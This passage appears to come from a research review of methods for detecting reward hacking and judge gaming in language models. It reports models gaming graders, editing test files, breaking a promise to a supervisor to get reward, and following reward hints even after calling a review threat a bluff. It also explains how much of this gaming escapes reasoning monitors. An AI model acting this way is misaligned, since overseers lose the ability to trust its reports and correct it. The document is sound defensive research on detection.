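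### Claude Mythos 5 and environments with model judges

The closest evidence on model judges comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. The researchers studied coding environments, each a set of training tasks with its own way of assigning reward. They used the environments' prompts and objectives to sort them into groups with a higher or lower risk that model judges would be exploited. They examined a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one in important ways.

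They again ran the NLA on 50 random tokens per episode. A Claude model then read the flagged descriptions and the surrounding text, and decided whether the episode showed unwritten awareness and, if so, whether it was nominal or exploitative. Both kinds were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. The model under study almost never wrote about either kind.

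One would expect this pattern if training with model judges taught the model to think about them. However, the Claude classifier that made the final decision also received a summary of each training environment. If the summary showed that a judge was scoring the model's behaviour, the classifier might have been more likely to call the same description exploitative.

The researchers checked the result with a simpler measure that doesn't involve generated text. They recorded the activation at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions, one of which adds that the assistant is using a style that exploits a language-model judge. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives a direction $d$. For an activation $h$ from a coding episode, the score is the cosine similarity

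$$\frac{(h - \bar{h}) \cdot d}{\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations collected. A high score means that the model's state differs from the average in roughly the way that mentioning the judge changed it.

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, they were also higher in episodes the NLA method had identified as aware. The second comparison is more useful because the two groups of environments differ in many ways besides their graders. Sparse autoencoders again failed to provide a measure.

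Two measures can agree on averages but disagree about individual episodes. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with an NLA and with similar directions, and the two measures were only weakly correlated across transcripts. Many test scenarios differed clearly from real use on the NLA measure but not on the directions. The same may be true of grader awareness. If so, the method would be better for comparing environments than for deciding whether a particular answer was gamed.

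### What the reasoning monitor saw during training

Anthropic compared snapshots of the model from different points in training. In the high-risk environments, nominal and exploitative awareness both increased over training, though nominal awareness did so more clearly. A monitor that read the model's reasoning also flagged more episodes as training went on, but still far fewer than the NLA method did.

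That monitor, described earlier, flags references to guidelines or instructions that the task doesn't contain. It could easily overlook a model that wrote plainly about pleasing a judge, so the gap doesn't measure how much gaming a purpose-built monitor would miss. But since the model almost never wrote about its awareness, a better monitor prompt could probably have recovered only a little of it. A developer who watched only the monitor would have seen the right trend but badly underestimated its size.

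### Suppressing the awareness

The Mythos 5 study also tested whether the awareness changes what the model does. The researchers used steering, which alters a model's activations while it writes, to suppress three directions associated with being graded or with exploiting a judge. They applied it to a random sample of the high-risk environments and kept it weak enough that output quality barely suffered.

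Steering made three habits less common in what the model wrote to users: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. It also lowered the part of the reward that depended on the model's behaviour, and the drop was largest for the direction derived from the phrase about a style that exploits a judge. Steering affected how the model presented its work more than it affected the solutions themselves.

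These habits closely resemble the self-praise that one of CHERRL's biased judges rewarded. In the calf answer, the equivalent might be "I have been careful to flag what I can't assess from here", which sounds responsible whether or not the advice is good. Anthropic says that graders encourage these habits and that the habits are not obviously desirable. The experiment links the model's internal representation of a grader to behaviour that earns reward but may not help the user, even though the model almost never writes about the grader.

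The connection is less certain than it appears, because a direction can represent more than its label describes. The direction that reduced reward most when suppressed came from a phrase about style, so suppressing it may have made the writing plainer without affecting any belief about a judge. Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to a direction's meaning. In Anthropic's parallel experiment on evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, some meaningless control directions, taken from pairs of sentences about a train, affected misbehaviour about as much as the most effective relevant direction.

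Another experiment in the card suggests that grader awareness is only part of the cause. Anthropic found little such awareness in coding transcripts from its own staff's use of the model. When it rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the model's habits became less common and its reward fell, but the NLA measure of grader awareness dropped only modestly. Some of the habits must therefore depend on other features of the training prompts, as selected habits would.

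Anthropic did not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment, and suppressing grader awareness produced no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. But Anthropic had no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to violate the spirit of a task. It said a controlled test would steer the model towards grader awareness and check whether exploitation increased.

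### From code to advice and essays

All of the Mythos 5 measurements of grader awareness come from coding environments, so applying them to essays or medical advice is an extrapolation. It is plausible for habits of presentation, because an answer about a swollen calf gives a model as many chances to sound careful as a report on a code change does. But a patient's single question may look much less like a graded exercise than a coding task does, and the o3 checkpoint rarely mentioned oversight on single-turn chat questions.

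One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to everyday requests. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to please reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal this. A model like this could have a reason to leave out the most important advice when answering the calf question.

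The researchers had an AI agent investigate why the model behaved oddly. With an NLA, the agent could identify the cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed that the recipe contained chocolate, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

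This shows that activations can contain a reason for pleasing a judge that a model has learned to hide. But the model had learned about these preferences from documents that described them as flaws in reward models. A model that learns to write reassuring endings through reward alone may not represent the idea that reward models favour them. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the trained model, so its descriptions may have drawn on its own memory of the invented study. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular preferences but not reward models, so finding no mention of a judge in one layer doesn't rule it out in another.

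*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* fine-tuned three small open models on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples from *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of text tasks that a model can game. The researchers then trained a classifier on features of the activations, using only the models fine-tuned entirely on hacking examples or entirely on ordinary instructions. The classifier gives each token a probability of hacking, averages these probabilities over the response and four layers of the network, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

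The table gives the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. These scores are for answers written without a chain of thought.

| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
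| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

GPT-4o labelled each answer using the labelling prompt described earlier, so the scores measure agreement with its labels, and it may miss the same subtle gaming that a judge would reward. The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If GPT-4o labelled 82% of a model's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90.

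The classifier may also have learned to detect something other than hacking. Its training examples came from two differently fine-tuned models, so any difference in the models' style could help separate them. For the mixed models, its output might partly reflect the fine-tuning data instead of the answer it is classifying. The paper does not test whether the monitor catches gaming that a reader of the reasoning would miss, so it provides little evidence about gaming that doesn't appear in the text.

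When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen, regardless of how long the reasoning was. A monitor that sampled only the end of the reasoning would therefore work better on Qwen than on Llama.

### How far to trust the readings

Anthropic cautions in the Mythos 5 card that a description shows at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In one of the card's examples, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it, which the task had not forbidden. The agent's written reasoning recognised that the task was graded but justified a choice as ordinary engineering. The NLA described that justification as reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. If the description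 is right, the justification was a rationalisation. But the written reasoning had already mentioned grading, and a language model asked to describe that moment could have made up the rest.

The classifiers can also misread the descriptions. For evaluation awareness, two of the NLA researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their classifier 97% of the time. They had found it hard to write a prompt that separated real references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. The same problem must arise with graders, since "a coding task with strict requirements" might or might not imply one. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 cards describe no similar check for grader awareness. Such a check would test only how well the classifier read the descriptions, which could themselves be wrong.

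Nearly every part of the method also relies on Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the examples that started the NLA's training, the verbaliser is a copy of a Claude model, and Claude models classify its descriptions. If Claude models tend to associate tidy, self-contained coding tasks with graders, the same mistake could enter at several stages and look like agreement. The cosine scores offer some protection because no model writes or interprets them, although the phrases used to compute them are also about grading.

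The differences between settings are harder to explain as invention, because an NLA that mentioned graders at random would do so about as often in real use and low-risk environments as in high-risk ones. But the NLA might still be responding to text that looks like a graded exercise. Researchers could test this by running the same transcripts through the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, and comparing the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs appear to work on pretrained models too. If the pretrained model's activations produced just as many mentions of graders, the text would be enough to explain them. If they produced far fewer, the later training would be the more likely source.

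By December 2026, Anthropic was relying more on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that these tools now form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey shares the concern that models are becoming harder to monitor through their text, and gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

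## Behavioural tests of reliance on the grader

A behavioural test changes the model's situation and checks whether its actions change too, so researchers don't have to interpret its activations or written reasoning. To test for judge gaming, they can change what the model believes its grader rewards, or cut its reasoning short and see whether it still earns the reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

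*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions. The researchers therefore put the grader's rewards and the developer's intentions in conflict.

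The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and transcripts, written as if certain facts were true. Stating the conflict in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI acting on it, because the model could just imitate that behaviour.

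At first they taught the model about one party at a time, which did not work. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law preferred a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore always sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards a certain feature and that the other party prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. With $p_1$ as the share of the first copy's programs that have the feature and $p_2$ as the share of the second's, the measure is

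$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. If the feature appears in 90% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is about 3.0. The logarithm matters when a feature is already very common or very rare. For example, 99% and 95% differ by only 4 percentage points but give a gap of about 1.7.

The features were three choices of Python style with no right answer: list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists) or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The four parties were the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. With three features, six pairings of parties and two directions, there were 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from the o3 run in which metagaming had increased,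 all from before safety training.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
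|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer agentic coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These probabilities look more certain than they are, because they account only for the limited number of programs sampled. The researchers fine-tuned one copy per setting, so differences between fine-tuning runs could also affect the results. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of one another, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. All four checkpoints also come from a single training run, which is a bigger limitation.

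The later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap. The increase persisted among traces that recalled the documents correctly, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each party. But on ten of the evaluations, keeping only these traces left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's traces, so the comparison uses few examples.

To validate the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Both had learned to edit test files instead of solving coding tasks. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward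 hacking less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models seem to have learned a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as the specific habit of editing tests.

A second validation gave less clear results. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. The test identified the right party for the first two, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the gap moved towards users on all four evaluations. That is plausible, but it also means a change in the gap between two versions of a model is more informative than the gap for a single version.

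### Breaking a promise for the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then break the promise and finish the job, or keep the promise and admit failure. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise after fine-tuning.

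| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning. This would make sense if the model already assumed that graders reward completion, although the documents may also have affected its honesty in other ways. A log-falsification test also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

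A monitor could easily flag one published trace from the late checkpoint. The model recalls that OpenAI's leadership counts any lie as a failure, even if the task succeeds. It reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail. It then describes its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this trace as an illustration, but they say the model's reasoning often makes the choice explicit.

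They do not say how often, and a count would be useful. By the calculation used in the thyroid experiment, swapping the two parties' preferences accounts for at least $(0.87 - 0.09)/0.87$, or 90%, of the late checkpoint's broken promises in the first condition. Coders could then estimate how much of this behaviour a reader of the reasoning would miss by counting how many of the traces for those broken promises gave the grader's preference as a reason.

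### Stated reasoning as evidence and as a measure

In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call stated reasoning about graders evidence of reward-seeking but a "poor systematic measurement tool". A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or write at length about graders and then do something that doesn't follow from what it wrote. To know whether the belief mattered, one has to see what the model would have done with a different belief.

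The paper compares the model's stated aims with its final actions on a set of evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking. The early and late checkpoints stated an aim of satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and took a final action directed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Even if every transcript with a stated aim also had such an action, at least 18% of those actions came without a stated aim. The true share could be much higher, because the paper doesn't report how many transcripts had both. The comparison is also rough, since a small language model assigned both labels. Many of the prompts also stated what the grader rewarded or left a grading script for the model to find, which would encourage it to mention graders.

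The coding-style experiments suggest that reading the chain of thought can miss much more of the grader's influence. On the ten evaluations added for the o3 checkpoints, the researchers counted traces that mentioned any preference from the documents. Even among the longest fifth of traces, the share was about 1% at the first checkpoint and 11% at the last. Yet on the same evaluations, 20 of 30 comparisons gave a probability above 0.95 that the grader's influence on coding style had grown. Some of that influence probably never appeared in the traces. The researchers don't report the gap among traces that never mention the documents, which would be needed to confirm this.

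Getting around a promise takes several steps, whereas choosing quotation marks takes no planning. The model often did write out its reasons when getting around a promise, as expected from the necessity argument.

The model's stated reasoning also didn't show the trend. On most groups of tests, the model mentioned satisfying a grader about as often at the late checkpoint as at the early one, and on one group it did so less often. A developer who counted only these statements would have concluded that the model's reliance on its grader was stable or falling. But the model did search for grading scripts more often on the evaluations designed to test for reward-seeking, so the conclusion depends on what the developer counts.

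Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their test, which states the parties' preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints usually sided with the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more often. The researchers attribute this to metagaming, in which a model that suspects a test may reason about what the tester wants. This reasoning occasionally led the model to choose against the stated grader.

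The researchers' case against the prompt-based test is partly circular. They expected reward-seeking to increase with training, and they count the test's failure to find an increase as evidence against it. Yet, like the fine-tuning test, it had correctly identified which party a model was trying to please when the researchers knew the answer. The better argument is that its results are unstable. With the preferences in the user's message, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 points against one party and 40 against the other. After the researchers added one odd line that made the prompt look like a test, the gaps became −9 and −5.

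### Contrastive beliefs about a model judge

Nobody has published this kind of test for essays or advice. It would have an important advantage there, because researchers would only have to check for an easily recognised feature and would not have to decide which answer is better. For the calf question, one set of documents could say that the judge used in training rewards a definite diagnosis while patients prefer an admission of uncertainty. A second set would say the reverse. The researchers would then count how often each copy of the model claims to know what is wrong with the leg.

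The test requires moderate resources for a laboratory. In the coding study, each copy trained on 9,200 documents, or about 20 million tokens. A minimal test with two copies would need about 41 million tokens, while the full set of 36 copies used about 740 million per checkpoint. The researchers trained only a small add-on to the network for the open models, but they fine-tuned the o3 checkpoints in full. The test also requires access to fine-tuning and someone to write and check the documents.

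The main difficulty would be interpreting a small gap, because a model might know what the documents say about the judge but fail to connect it with a patient's question. This happened on some coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model may attend to graders when coding but in conversation rely on a sense of what pleases users.

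The gap measures how much the model changes its answers when it is given information about the judge's preferences. Even a large gap would not show how many of the model's current answers game the judge, because a model could have a strong tendency to adapt its answers to such information but lack that information about its actual judge.

The test would also miss habits that a model picked up in training without forming any belief about a judge. That limitation could be useful in studying a model that was trained with a deliberately biased judge and now ends most answers with a reassuring line. Researchers would teach one copy that the judge rewards such endings and patients dislike them, and teach the other the reverse. If both copies kept the endings, the model would probably be acting from habit, and a monitor would be unlikely to find a plan in its reasoning. If each copy instead followed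 what it had been taught about the judge's preferences, the model would be using a belief about the judge, and researchers could check whether that belief appeared in its reasoning.

### Reward hints against instructions

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the same o3 run. The user asks for one kind of number, while a stray field suggests that another kind will earn reward. In a version that Højmark and colleagues show, the user asks for a random odd number, a block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint answers 4. Testers can score the answer without reading the reasoning.

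The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3, which had been through safety training. The model still followed the hint when the researchers renamed the reward field. They also encoded the hint in brainfuck, a programming language notoriously hard to read, and the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and used it.

Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain all of this. The prompt variants said that this was a test of reward hacking, that following the hint would be misaligned, and that the developers did not want it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, even when the prompt said that humans would review its reasoning in every such case. Sometimes it did so after concluding that the threat of review was a bluff.

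The traces were long and went through almost every possible reading of the prompt, so the result is best understood as a bias towards one reading. According to the post, it is tricky to interpret. In the paper, Højmark and colleagues ran five more prompt-based tests, including a similar task. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

This test would take very little work or compute to adapt, because it needs no training and the answers are short. A developer could add a field to the calf question saying that the score rises with certainty, then compare a few hundred answers with and without it. But the model might reasonably take the field as an instruction about style. The test would also reveal little about preferences learned in training, like other tests that state the scoring in the prompt.

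### How early the model can secure the reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduces TRACE, a method that tests the reasoning itself. TRACE assumes that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the task, so a model that cheats should be able to earn its reward after only a small part of its reasoning, even if the full trace is long and looks legitimate.

The researchers cut a trace at successive points and force the model to answer from what it has written so far. On mathematics problems, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace used. If $\hat r(t)$ is the average reward after a share $t$ of the trace, then

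$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \hat r(t)\,dt$$

Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution: rewarded answers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.28 |
| Copied answer: rewarded answers | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the areas. The threshold is the model's average score before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.35, the method would flag only the copied answer. Both full traces earn the reward, so their final scores don't distinguish them.

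The researchers planted two types of flaw. With an in-context loophole, the prompt reveals the answer, for example by presenting it as the problem's number. With a reward-model loophole, the scorer is faulty, for example because it accepts any negative number. They identified true hacks by changing the hint to a wrong answer or by scoring the response with the flaw removed.

On mathematics, TRACE's F1 score was more than 65% higher than that of the strongest reasoning monitor, a model with 72 billion parameters. On code, it was more than 30% higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter monitor. In one experiment with an in-context loophole, TRACE's F1 score reached nearly 1.0 on mathematics, while the monitor's levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6, while the monitor stayed below 0.1.

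Reward-model loopholes in mathematics were especially hard for the monitor to detect. Some models reasoned normally and then added a minus sign to the final answer, so their reasoning contained almost nothing suspicious. TRACE detected this because the same models already gave negative answers when forced to stop early. When the training data included both flawed and sound examples, TRACE still scored above 0.8 for both types of loophole, and the monitor scored lower.

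This comparison somewhat favours TRACE, which uses the flawed reward directly, while the monitor has to detect an exploit without knowing how the scoring works. The monitor was better at catching models that had to work out a hint, such as "3×3+3" in place of 12, because they worked it out in the chain of thought. The researchers also used TRACE scores to divide answers into two groups, and a language model that compared the groups identified the planted hint. But they had already told that model in its prompt that hacking cases typically had hints at the start, so this was a weak test of discovering an unknown flaw.

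The method could find a habit that involves no belief about a judge, which the contrastive test would miss. But its central assumption fits advice badly, because a capable model can answer the calf question well without any written reasoning. If its answers earned 70% of the points with no reasoning and 80% with all of it, the area would be about 0.75 whether the points came from sound advice or a confident tone. The researchers restrict TRACE to tasks where the model needs its reasoning to reach an answer. They also expect that a model trained to lower its TRACE score would learn to hide its hacks from the test, though they have not tried this.

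A modified version could be more useful if the judge's bias is known. Researchers could cut the trace as before, but record only whether each forced answer ends with the reassuring line that the judge rewards. If the line appears in 90% of answers at every cut, including the one with no reasoning, the model doesn't need the trace to produce it. If its frequency rises from 10% to 90% after a certain passage, the coders know which passage to read.

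Testing each trace would take much more computation than in mathematics, where a forced answer can be a single number. With ten cuts per trace and five 600-token answers at each cut, the model would write 30,000 tokens per trace. For 300 traces, it would write 9 million tokens and produce 15,000 answers to check. A simple text search could check for a stock phrase, but checking for unwarranted certainty would require another model as a judge.
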